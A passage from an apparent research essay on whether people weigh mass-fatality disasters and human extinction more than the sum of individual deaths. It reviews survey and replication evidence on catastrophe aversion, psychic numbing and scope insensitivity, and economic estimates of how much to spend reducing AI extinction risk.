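Another version of the survey supports this explanation. It described a disaster with a 0.5% yearly chance of killing 20,000 people, so that the disaster and the routine deaths both averaged 100 a year. People were willing to pay 291 yen to prevent an expected disaster death and 433 yen to prevent a routine one. The premium disappeared even though the disaster was five times larger than in the earlier version. This version did not mention nuclear power, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because adding the term to an otherwise identical description had no significant effect.

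So the figure of 60 is poor evidence of a multiple-fatality premium. Itaoka and colleagues consider the values of life implied by their survey generally unreliable. Japan had roughly 47 million households, so 30,000 yen from each would come to 1.4 trillion yen per life, over a thousand times the highest value then in normal use in the US and Europe. Answers to a simpler question at the start of the survey showed some sign of catastrophe aversion. About half the respondents had no preference between preventing routine deaths and preventing the same number of disaster deaths, but two-thirds of the others preferred to prevent the disaster deaths. This is a stronger preference for preventing large accidents than the London study found.

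The same problem could make extinction look more valuable to prevent than people really think it is. Suppose someone would pay w to remove a risk with probability p of killing n people. An economist would calculate the value they place on each expected death as:

w / (p × n)

If a person offers $50 whether the probability is 1% or 0.01%, the calculated value per life is a hundred times higher at 0.01%. This doesn't show that they think each death is a hundred times worse.

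### Dread, control and blame

People may want to pay more to prevent a disaster because of how it kills, whatever the number of victims. Sunstein has argued for a "bad death" premium in some circumstances, which Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) describe as including deaths that are especially frightening, that people cannot control or did not choose to risk, or that make others feel empathy for the victims. An AI catastrophe might meet all of these conditions. For example, most of the people it threatened would have had no say in building the system.

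Britain's Health and Safety Executive paid for three studies of this question because people fear some causes of death much more than others, as Loomes, Robinson and colleagues explain in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*. The first, by researchers in Newcastle, mainly covered causes that kill at once or nearly so, such as road and rail accidents. People dread rail accidents considerably more than road accidents, but dread had little effect on the value of rail safety. Jones-Lee and Spackman think this is probably because people also know rail accidents are rare, and feel less need to reduce a risk that is already small.

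Fires follow a similar pattern. *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety*, by Chilton, Covey and colleagues, reports a 1998 survey in which people valued preventing deaths in rail accidents, domestic fires and fires in public places less than preventing deaths on the road. If this is because low risk cancels out dread, the result might not carry over to AI. Someone who both dreads an AI catastrophe and thinks it quite likely would have two reasons to pay more.

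In a 2009 study by Viscusi, people valued preventing terrorism deaths about as highly as preventing traffic deaths, and valued preventing natural disaster deaths considerably less. Terrorist attacks and natural disasters can both kill many people at once, while most traffic accidents kill one or two, so the number who die together cannot explain this ranking. Blame might explain part of it, since nobody is responsible for an earthquake.

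A premium for the cause of death is easy to confuse with an extinction premium. Suppose someone counts each death caused by AI as two ordinary deaths. They would judge eight billion deaths from AI to be as bad as 16 billion ordinary ones, and the extra eight billion could be mistaken for the value they place on humanity's survival. But they would also count a single death caused by AI as two, so the extra weight doesn't depend on extinction. Researchers could measure the cause-of-death premium by asking people to compare one death caused by AI with one death on the road.

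The three-outcome question does not mix up the two premiums, because the cause of death affects both steps. If AI caused both catastrophes, the person in this example would find extinction uniquely bad only if their extinction premium exceeded 9.6 billion ordinary deaths, instead of 4.8 billion, so dread of AI would make that answer less likely.

### Limits that fall faster than the death toll rises

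Some regulators limit how often an accident of a given size may happen. If every death counted equally, an accident that killed ten times as many people would have to be ten times as rare. The guideline that the Netherlands long used for chemical plants and other hazardous sites was stricter. Accidents killing N or more people, for N of at least ten, were to happen no more often each year than:

0.001 / N²

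| Deaths | Dutch guideline | Limit if every death counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10 million years | Once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 1 billion years | Once in 10 million years |

An accident that killed 1,000 people therefore had to be 10,000 times as rare as one that killed ten. The guideline corresponds to a γ of 2 in f(n) = n^γ, so 1,000 deaths in one accident count as much as a million separate deaths. With Rheinberger's γ of 0.84 for road accidents, the same 1,000 deaths would count as much as 331 separate deaths.

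The Dutch formula was not designed for extinction, and applying it to extinction gives an absurd result. Eight billion deaths would count as 6.4 × 10¹⁹ separate deaths, about 128,000 times Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, even though the formula gives no value to future lives.

The idea that people are especially averse to accidents that kill many goes back to the early days of nuclear safety. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, traces one form of this aversion to the safety expert Farmer, who introduced it with a famous diagram of accident risks. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. The Commission inferred this from how society appeared to treat different dangers, and most surveys since then do not support it.

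British railways adopted a premium for preventing large accidents but later dropped it. In 1994 British Rail began to value preventing a death at £715,330, the same figure used for roads, when passengers or workers had a fair amount of control over the risk. It used £2 million, 2.8 times as much, when many people were at risk and had little or no control, or when the risk was already high. Experts chose the higher figure by considering dread, blame and lack of control as well as the possible number of deaths, so only part of the increase was a premium for scale. In 2003 the rail industry stopped distinguishing between small and large accidents and adopted the figure for roads in all cases, partly because of the survey evidence.

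The Health and Safety Executive also recommends a single value for preventing a death in all contexts except cancer, where it has argued for doubling the value. But the way the rules are applied may still include an informal premium for preventing accidents that kill many. British law requires a railway to make a safety improvement unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the reduction in risk. An inspectorate rule of thumb set the threshold ratio of cost to risk reduction between 1 and 2 where the risk to each person was low, and at 3 if an accident could also have wider effects on society.

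Rheinberger and Treich point out that standard cost-benefit analysis has no premium for large accidents. The American judge Richard Posner in effect added one when he estimated the benefit of preventing extinction in 2100. He assumed 12 billion deaths and valued each at $28 million, a figure he deliberately set too high to reflect the horror of extinction. If an ordinary death is valued at $8 million, the EPA figure that Rheinberger and Treich give, his premium was equivalent to another 30 billion deaths. He based the $28 million on his own judgment, not on a survey.

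### Should the rules be more averse than the public?

When the budget is fixed, paying more per life to prevent large accidents saves fewer lives overall. Under British Rail's two values, spending £20 million was justified if it prevented ten deaths in large accidents or about 28 in small ones. Someone who thinks each death matters equally will find it hard to defend preventing the ten instead of the 28.

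Frequency limits can also rule out the safer of two plants. A plant whose only possible accident would kill ten people and happens 0.9 times in 100,000 years meets the Dutch guideline. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and happens twice in a billion years breaks it, although the first plant has 45 times as many expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. In 1997 Evans and Verlander showed that following one means judging each option only by the accident size at which it does worst against the limit.

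The Swedish survey suggests that most people do not want to give up lives for rules that calm their fears, so public opinion gives regulators little reason to make that trade. Carlsson and colleagues offered a choice between a project that saved more people and one that saved fewer but made the public feel safer. Large majorities of both the public and the administrators chose the project that saved more, though about a third of the administrators were willing to save fewer in one version.

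Regulators have better reasons than public demand to be cautious about large accidents. Engineers can check their estimates of common accidents against records, but they have to calculate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and they may leave out an important cause. A stricter limit allows for such mistakes. Large accidents can also overwhelm hospitals, empty a region or destroy trust in an industry. The surveys mostly asked people to compare deaths alone. Regulators could estimate these wider losses directly instead of giving extra weight to each death, which would be too much for an accident with few wider effects and could be far too little for one that ended a society.

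## Why does concern fail to grow with the number of deaths?

People seem to judge numbers of victims partly as they judge brightness or weight, by comparison with what is already there. They also respond to the share of a problem that help would solve, and they take little notice of a number when they have nothing to compare it with. These findings have replicated better than the well-known claim that people give more to a single identified victim. But they don't easily explain why most people see a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people than between that catastrophe and extinction.

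### Judging deaths like brightness

Someone who can just feel the difference between 100 and 102 grams would need about 20 extra grams to notice a change in a one-kilogram weight. In the 19th century, E. H. Weber found that a barely noticeable change is a fixed percentage of the starting amount. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later described how strong a light or a sound seems with a power function:

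perceived strength = k × (actual strength)^β

Here k is a constant and β (beta) is usually below 1. In some studies of brightness, β is 0.5, so a light has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, argued that the same number of deaths seems smaller when the total is larger. Preventing 1,000 deaths may seem a great achievement if 2,000 people were going to die, but very little if 99,000 were. They cite an experiment by Summers and colleagues on how large the death tolls of wars seem, which found that perceived size grew as the toll raised to a power, β, of 0.32. At that rate, a war that kills nine times as many people seems only about twice as large. (The printed figure is three times, but 9 to the power 0.32 is about 2.) When Summers and colleagues gave the same tolls as deaths per day,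 β rose to 0.99, which is almost a straight line. The curve can't be a fixed feature of how people value lives, because it nearly disappears when the units change.

This β has the same form as the γ in studies of accidents, but β describes how large a death toll seems, while γ describes how bad people think the toll is when they choose between risks. A person could misjudge a war's death toll and still think every death in it matters equally.

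Psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims rises, involves emotion as well as perception. In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, Slovic (2007) argued that statistics of mass death arouse little emotion and so lead to little action. He concluded that people cannot rely on their moral feelings to respond to genocide and should turn to moral argument and international law.

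Another possible explanation for numbing is the mix of death tolls in the news. Olivola and Sagara concluded that people judge a toll by comparing it with others they have come across. In an article for the British Academy, Olivola points out that most deadly events kill very few people, so going from five deaths to 50 moves an event past many others, while going from 50,000 to 500,000 moves it past hardly any. If he is right, numbing should vary between countries according to how often people there hear of mass deaths, and 6.4 billion and eight billion deaths should feel much the same, since both exceed every toll anyone has heard of.

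### Refugees in small and large camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three experiments. In Study 1, 54 students imagined governing a small developing country and compared pairs of programmes that cost about the same. Two programmes would each save 4,500 lives by supplying clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with projects to improve roads or employment at home, but never with each other.

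The average rating was +0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one, on a scale from −6 (strongly preferring the home project) to +6 (strongly preferring the refugees). When asked directly, 44% of students said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger one and 42% had no preference. Few students mentioned two risks that might have counted against the larger camp, riots over scarce water and survivors catching the disease again. One student mentioned riots, and seven mentioned contagion, which several of them thought was a reason to help the larger camp.

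The difference was much bigger in Study 2, in which 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The average rating was 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Students would have sent the plane to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large one 59% of the time. They also saw slightly more benefit where other aid already met much of the need (5.73, compared with 5.27).

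However, each scenario described the aid as a percentage. The plane would raise the share of water needs met from 5% to 50% in one small camp, and from 5% to 7% in one large camp. The question was about the benefit of sending the plane "to this camp", which a student could easily take to mean how much it would help the camp as a whole. The figure of 1,500 lives appeared only in the introduction, and just 60% of the students correctly said afterwards that the plane would save about the same number of lives in either kind of camp.

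In Study 3, 165 students imagined running a foundation and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. For 65% of them, this number rose with the disease's annual death toll. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. The students whose numbers rose may partly have been guessing what a good treatment could achieve, since a treatment can save more people when the disease kills more people.

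The same students then ranked three treatments side by side. One would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and another 20,000 of 290,000. This time over 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved, and about 16% by the proportion. (The published percentages add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong.) Most people apparently go by the number of lives saved when the totals are easy to compare.

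### One child or eight

Numbing would be more extreme if total concern, not just concern per victim, fell as the number of victims grew. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute to life-saving treatment for one sick child or for a group of eight. Identifying the victims with details such as a picture made people more generous mainly when there was only one child.

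In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether giving falls as soon as a second child is added. In a hypothetical version, Swedish students offered an average of 37.7 kronor to one hungry child and 26.3 to two. With real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, and the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. In another experiment, 107 students made decisions about one, two and eight children, knowing that one of their answers would count. They gave an average of 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor, so the amount per child fell from about 25 kronor to less than three. Activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling also fell, which the researchers took as a sign that helping larger groups gave people less pleasure.

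Presenting the children as a family removed the decline. Students offered 20 kronor to eight unrelated children but 32 kronor to eight children shown in one photograph as a family, about as much as students offered a single child. The study had only 131 students in five groups, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. If the effects are real, people can feel as strongly about a group as about one person when they think of the group as a unit.

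### Which findings hold up

Later studies with much larger samples support some of these results and contradict others. The table gives partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after setting other factors aside.

| Finding | Original | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Aid seems more beneficial in a small camp (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, Study 2) | 0.55 | 0.62 and 0.24 |
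| Aid to a small camp does better against projects at home (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, Study 1) | 0.14 | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, all in the opposite direction |
| Identifying victims matters mainly for a single victim (Kogut and Ritov) | 0.06 | No effect found |

*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports five replications of the two camp experiments, with 4,799 people in the US and Britain. In all three attempts at Study 1, people instead preferred to help the larger camp, perhaps because 250,000 refugees sounded like a worse emergency. Study 2 replicated both times with a large effect, but that experiment gave people percentages.

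Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2014) found in *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions* that people were more motivated to help when the reference group was smaller, even though they could compare all the versions. Their answers suggested that the help seemed more useful to them, not that they felt more sympathy or distress. This is better evidence of a proportion effect, a preference for saving a larger share of a group, than of fading emotion.

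The evidence on single victims is weaker. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions. Participants said how much of an imagined $5 they would give to one sick child or to eight. Neither the number of children nor whether they were identified made a detectable difference.

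The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described only by statistics. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is an influential demonstration of it. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated this work, identifiability explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's register of replications. Maier, Wong and Feldman also reanalysed a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which had found a weak correlation of 0.05 between identifiability and helping. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimated correlation to practically zero (0.002).

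A broader meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), covers 41 studies with 13,259 participants and finds more support for numbing. People said they would help larger groups of victims less, and they also gave them less help in practice. They expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would achieve less, but their empathic concern did not fall significantly. The meta-analysis could overstate the effect if researchers left null findings unpublished, and Majumder and colleagues' sample was about a seventh the size of the meta-analysis's combined sample.

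Even the failed replications don't suggest that people give more when more lives are at stake. Majumder and colleagues told participants that $500,000 would save either one child or a group of eight. Participants gave no more for the eight than for the one, though they should have if they valued every life equally. So there is good evidence that giving often fails to rise with the number of victims, but the evidence that it falls is mixed.

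Having more beneficiaries can also increase donations in ordinary fundraising. A study of the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, summarized by Vuković (2025), found that appeals for around five or six people tended to raise more than appeals for one. Visitors to the site see several appeals at once, so the result fits Study 3 of the disease experiments, in which people took more account of the number of lives when they could compare. However, real appeals also differ in many ways besides the number of people.

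### People whom donors cannot help

People may also be less willing to help victims they can reach when they know of others they can't. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) use the term "pseudoinefficacy" for the false sense that help achieves nothing because it leaves others unhelped. In one of their experiments, 94 Swedish students could give real money to a hungry child. They gave an average of 26.5 kronor when they saw one child, and 20.2 when they saw two and knew the money would help only one.

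A larger experiment with 543 Americans measured "warm glow", the pleasure people expect from giving, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who imagined helping one child expected an average of 54.9 when no other child appeared and 47.1 when six others appeared whom they could not help. The difference between these separate groups has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain much of it. People who imagined helping two children while leaving out a third even expected slightly more warm glow than those who imagined helping two with nobody left out. The predicted drop in warm glow when some children could not be helped was clearer when the same people rated every scenario.

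If the effect is real, it probably affects how much priority people give to preventing extinction more than how bad they think extinction is. Cutting the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9% would prevent eight million expected deaths but leave almost all of the risk in place. People who focus on the remaining 4.9% may feel the effort is hardly worthwhile, even if they think extinction would be terrible.

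### Paying for birds and for lives

Scope insensitivity means that people state similar values for very different quantities. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what their households would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88. If people had valued every bird equally, an $80 offer for 2,000 birds would have implied $8,000 for 200,000. The actual rise corresponds to a β of about 0.02, a much flatter curve than the one for wars.

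People's budgets are limited, so we shouldn't expect payments to rise in proportion to the number saved. A reader's comment on the forum post *Scope insensitivity* points out that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000, whatever they think the swans are worth. But limited budgets don't explain why payments hardly rose at all, since many people who can afford $80 could also afford $120.

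In a stronger reply, the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaire had also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the whole population. Respondents could reasonably have thought that all three losses were small. Richard Carson reviewed such tests in 1997 and found that in most of them people offered more for larger quantities. Defenders of stated-preference studies therefore see the bird survey as badly designed, not as proof that people ignore quantity.

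Many surveys do find some response to the number of lives at stake, but that response can be very small. If people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $100 to save 200,000, a large enough sample would show a statistically significant rise, even though the value per bird would have fallen by almost 99%. Such a fall could make sense for birds, because someone who cares about a species may not mind much how many individuals die as long as the species survives, but that reason is harder to accept for human lives.

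In a British experiment reported in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people to act as a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 flood-protection projects. On average, participants spent £13,175 to save one person in the UK, about £14,900 to save five (£2,972 each), and about £23,100 to save 32 (£721 each). They therefore spent only 1.75 times as much to save 32 times as many people. The spending limit cannot explain much of this, because only two or three participants reached it in any of these cases.

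The instructions told participants not to spend unnecessary money, and some may have assumed that one flood barrier costs about the same whether it protects one house or ten. But the same people also read 200 headlines about real people in danger while in a brain scanner. Their brain responses to threatened lives in the UK declined as the numbers rose. For lives abroad, responses rose at first and then fell. Responses to the possible loss of lottery credits increased with the amount, so participants were not simply ignoring large numbers.

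*When is more better?* links insensitivity to quantity to three conditions: people rely on feeling instead of calculation, they judge options one at a time, and they can't tell whether a quantity is large or small without a comparison. Most questions about extinction meet at least two of these conditions. Few people have an intuitive sense of how many eight billion deaths is, and a survey that asks only about extinction gives them no smaller disaster to compare it with.

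### Does numbing explain the answers about extinction?

Numbing seems to fit the answers to Schubert's three-outcome question. If every death counts equally, the first difference, between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, is four times as large as the second, between 80% and 100% dying. If f(n) is n to the power 0.32, as in the study of wars, the first difference is more than 13 times as large. The last 20% of deaths then add very little, so a numbed person should be more likely to choose the first difference.

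But a downward bend also lowers the premium needed to find extinction uniquely bad, as the curve for road accidents did. With the curve for wars, a premium of about 1,270 separate deaths would be enough. Anyone who cared more about humanity's survival than about saving a village of that size from separate accidents should then find extinction uniquely bad. So if numbing reduces only concern about the deaths, it makes the majority's answer harder to explain.

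People may also be numb to the number of future lives. Suppose that the extinction premium consists entirely of those lives and that they lie on the same curve. X future lives then add a premium of X^β, and the second difference is greater if:

X^β > 2 × (0.8N)^β − N^β

X has to be more than 4.8 billion with a β of 1, and more than about 5.0 billion with a β of 0.32. This minimum never rises above 5.12 billion, however flat the curve. Numbing that affects both groups equally therefore makes almost no difference to the answer.

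Numbing can explain why most people did not find extinction uniquely bad only if it weakens concern for future people much more than concern for the people who die. It may well do so, since future people have no names or faces and their number is hard to imagine. But that effect would be hard to distinguish from simply forgetting about the future. A reminder of the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, even though it did not identify any future individuals.

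### Losing part of a group or all of it

Proportion effects could lead people to judge either difference as greater. If people think of each difference as a loss from what remains, the first is a loss of 80% of humanity and the second is a loss of everyone who is left. Losing all of a group may feel worse than losing most of one, so this favours the second difference. If people think of rescues instead, preventing the 80% catastrophe saves everyone it would have killed, while turning extinction into an 80% catastrophe saves only a fifth of the people in danger. That favours the first difference. Researchers could test this by describing the same outcomes to one group of participants as losses and to another as rescues.

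Comparisons between extinction and ordinary deaths are more likely to exaggerate the premium people place on humanity's survival. A health programme that prevented a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year would save eight billion lives in about 1,300 years, but nine-tenths of each year's deaths would still occur. Preventing extinction would save everyone in danger at once. People who prefer complete solutions might therefore choose to prevent extinction even if they valued humanity's survival only for the lives saved.

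Some evidence suggests that the ends of the scale matter more to people than the numbers between them. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students to choose between two responses to a chemical leak. The first carried equal chances of 60 deaths and 40 deaths, and the second carried equal chances of 150 deaths and none. About half chose the second, and many explained that they wanted the chance of no deaths. When its better outcome was one death instead of none, only 34% chose it. The one victim had a name and a photograph, so the result may partly reflect a stronger reaction to an identified victim. The change from "many" to "all" also may not have the same effect as the change from "none" to "one".

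Thinking of humanity as a unit could also keep numbing from reducing the extra concern people have about extinction. If eight children can attract as much help as one when they form a family, people might respond to the end of humanity as a single loss. They would then care a great deal about the end of the group, even though the last billion deaths would add little to their concern.

### A mistake or a considered view?

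The Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could discuss the destruction of whole cities impersonally. He called himself "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million", which was a failure by his own standards. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also consider it a failure, because they think that in most circumstances the value of saving a life should not depend on how many other people are in danger.

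Small and colleagues are more cautious, saying that there is no correct amount to give to someone in need, so a generous gift to one victim isn't an error in itself. Some people also believe on principle that numbers matter less than they seem to. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people on each side should not by itself decide whom to save. Someone who agrees with Taurek could respond the same way to different death tolls without being emotionally numb.

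The best way to tell these explanations apart is to see whether people keep their answers when they can compare cases and see the implications. Much of the numbing in these studies does not persist under those conditions. It almost disappeared when Summers and colleagues expressed war deaths per day, and most students in the disease experiment chose to save the most lives when they saw the treatments together. Proportion effects are more persistent. Erlandsson and colleagues still found one in direct comparisons, and 44% of the students in the first refugee experiment openly preferred to save lives in the smaller camp. Some of these students may believe that solving a larger share of a problem is better, though others may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier ratings.

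Correcting people's inconsistencies does not necessarily make them care more about large numbers of victims. When Small and colleagues taught donors that people give inconsistently, the donors gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. Maier, Wong and Feldman could not reproduce the underlying effect, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people's "corrected" concern would equal their concern for one victim multiplied by the number of victims.

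Researchers could show people what their own curves imply about extinction. Someone whose values really followed the curve for wars, and who had no extinction premium, would have to let all eight billion people die to prevent 1,500 separate fatal accidents. Almost everyone would presumably refuse, and researchers could then ask why. People who answer that eight billion deaths are obviously worse than 1,500 would be correcting f, while those who answer that humanity must not end would be revealing a premium. Researchers could also separate the two without relying on people's explanations, by asking the same question about a catastrophe that kills 80% of people but from which recovery is certain.

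## What is left out when AI catastrophe is valued as a personal risk of death?

Valuing AI catastrophe as a personal risk of death mainly leaves out any value that people place on humanity's survival beyond their own. Economists who use this method add up what each person would pay to avoid dying, which sets the extinction premium to zero. The totals are already enormous without it. A premium just large enough to make someone find extinction uniquely bad would raise them by 60%, which is less than they would rise if the assumed risk went from 1% to 2%.

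### From $10 million a life to 5% of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

The $100,000 protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, so it makes sense to spread the cost. If the danger could come at any time in the next 20 years, spreading $100,000 over that period comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones rounds this to 5% and gives a range of 5–10% for a danger 10 to 20 years away.

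Jones uses Covid-19 to show that sacrifices on this scale are realistic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, or about $3,400 a person, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk would have been worth $30,000 a person. But Jones admits there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that Covid precautions mostly protected the people who took them, whereas one country's spending on AI safety would protect the whole world. And since Covid-19 did not threaten to end humanity, the response to it is not evidence about the extinction premium.

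The $100,000 is also the value of removing the whole risk, so spending that removes a tenth of it is worth only $10,000. Jones built a model to allow for this. In his baseline case, half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, though it was zero in a third of them. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion as at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

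These percentages look much too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The units are probably mismatched, because Jones seems to weigh the benefit against one year's lost consumption instead of ten. If all ten years of costs were counted, even the first dollar would bring only about 40 cents of benefit in the baseline case, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

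AI safety could still be a good investment. Jones had to guess how well the spending would work, and his baseline guess is pessimistic, with nearly $30 trillion removing only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. But the simple figure of 5% is best read as an upper limit, which applies to spending that eliminates a 1% risk.

### A 1% risk for everyone, or certain death for 1%

A 1% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a randomly chosen 1% of people both give each person a 1% risk of death. Each person would therefore pay the same $100,000 to avoid either, and the totals would also be equal. This valuation leaves out the possibility of human extinction, which exists only in the first case, since about 7.9 billion people would survive the second.

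The same thing happens at any death toll. Let v be the value of a statistical life, and suppose an event with probability p kills n of the N people alive, at random. Each person's risk is p × n / N, so together they would pay:

N × v × (p × n / N) = v × p × n

Dividing by v × p gives the badness of the event in deaths, which is n. So f is a straight line, and when n reaches N the total is N, with nothing left over for E. The result would be the same even if everyone cared deeply about humanity's future, because they are paying only for their own survival.

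Chevalier notes that Jones must assume that losing all human life costs the same as the sum of the individual losses, and that this may not match what societies will pay. Lashkari also questions whether human extinction equals the death of all individuals in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*.

Chevalier looked for evidence in US spending on defence against asteroids. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That prevents about 4,000 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones uses ten times as much, $7.5 million, for a life ten years from now. About 40% of the risk in Chevalier's estimate comes from asteroids that would destroy a city, not a country. Leaving those out raises the spending per expected death prevented to about $1.2 million,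 still well below Jones's figure.

One explanation she offers is that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. The other is that they care but can't judge such small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians. The second seems more likely, because 60% of American adults in a 2023 survey she cites thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority.

### How much a premium would add

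Suppose someone counts every death equally and adds a premium of 0.6N for extinction, which is the threshold for finding extinction uniquely bad in Schubert's 80% experiment. Extinction is then as bad as 1.6N deaths, so avoiding it is worth 1.6 times as much as it would be if only the deaths counted.

| Assumed risk of extinction | Value per person, deaths only | Value per person, premium of 0.6N |
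|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| 2% | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $800,000 |

At a risk of 1%, the premium adds $60,000 a person. Raising the risk to 2% adds $100,000 without any premium. Starting from 1%, an extra percentage point matters more than any premium smaller than eight billion deaths. (The larger sums in the table are not realistic payments, since the value of a statistical life describes small risks.)

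Experts' estimates differ by much more than one percentage point. Jones uses 1% but cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 9% if governments and companies make pragmatic efforts to prevent it, and 8 points higher if they carry on as usual. A catastrophic outcome need not be extinction, but the gap shows how much an estimate can depend on the assumed scenario.

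The dollar value placed on each life can matter even more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of human extinction at $487–600 trillion, based on either the world's total wealth or a value of $50,000 a life taken from Posner. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80,000 trillion, over 130 times the higher figure. Wealth is a strange measure because it leaves out the deaths of people who own nothing.

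Some people have proposed much larger premiums than 0.6N. In one variant, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American. This triples the value at stake, equivalent to a premium of 2N. Counting Sagan's 500 trillion future people would multiply the original value by more than 60,000, and the choice between 1% and 2% would then hardly matter.

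### A planner who values consumption

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers what an imaginary planner acting for humanity would give up to avoid extinction, rather than what individuals would pay. The planner values the satisfaction that people get from consumption over all future time, gives later years less weight, and counts every year after extinction as zero. This planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction from AI. Even for risks of about 1%, the planner would give up at least 10%.

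The 87.5% depends heavily on how rich the planner expects people to become. Growiec and Prettner assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, that safe AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year indefinitely, and that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. Under the first of these assumptions, the share of consumption the planner would keep works out as:

e^(−p × (ln C + g/ρ))

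Here p is the chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate, and C is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which the planner gives life no value. For the sacrifice to be 87.5%, C must be about 47,000. If C were 100, the sacrifice would be 77%, and with the original C but growth of only 5%, it would be 71%.

Unlike Jones's baseline, this calculation includes people not yet born. But it doesn't count deaths, and it gives humanity's survival no value apart from the consumption that survival makes possible. Population size doesn't enter the formula directly, so a near-extinction catastrophe that left the survivors as rich as before would apparently count as no loss. The 87.5% therefore can't be converted into a premium. It also follows from values the two economists chose, so it isn't evidence of what the public thinks.

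### One person's death and everyone's

According to *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a purely selfish person sees no difference between their own death and the end of humanity. Let m be the yearly chance that the person dies while humanity survives, and M the yearly chance of extinction. A benefit t years away is then worth (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t times as much as the same benefit today, because the person must survive both risks to enjoy it. Jones's method suits purely selfish people.

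Someone who cares about their descendants discounts future benefits less. If births exactly replace deaths, the family can still enjoy a benefit after any one member has died, but not after extinction, so the weight becomes (1 − M)^t. With m at 1% and M at 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps 58% of its value for the selfish person and 95% for someone who cares about the whole family line equally.

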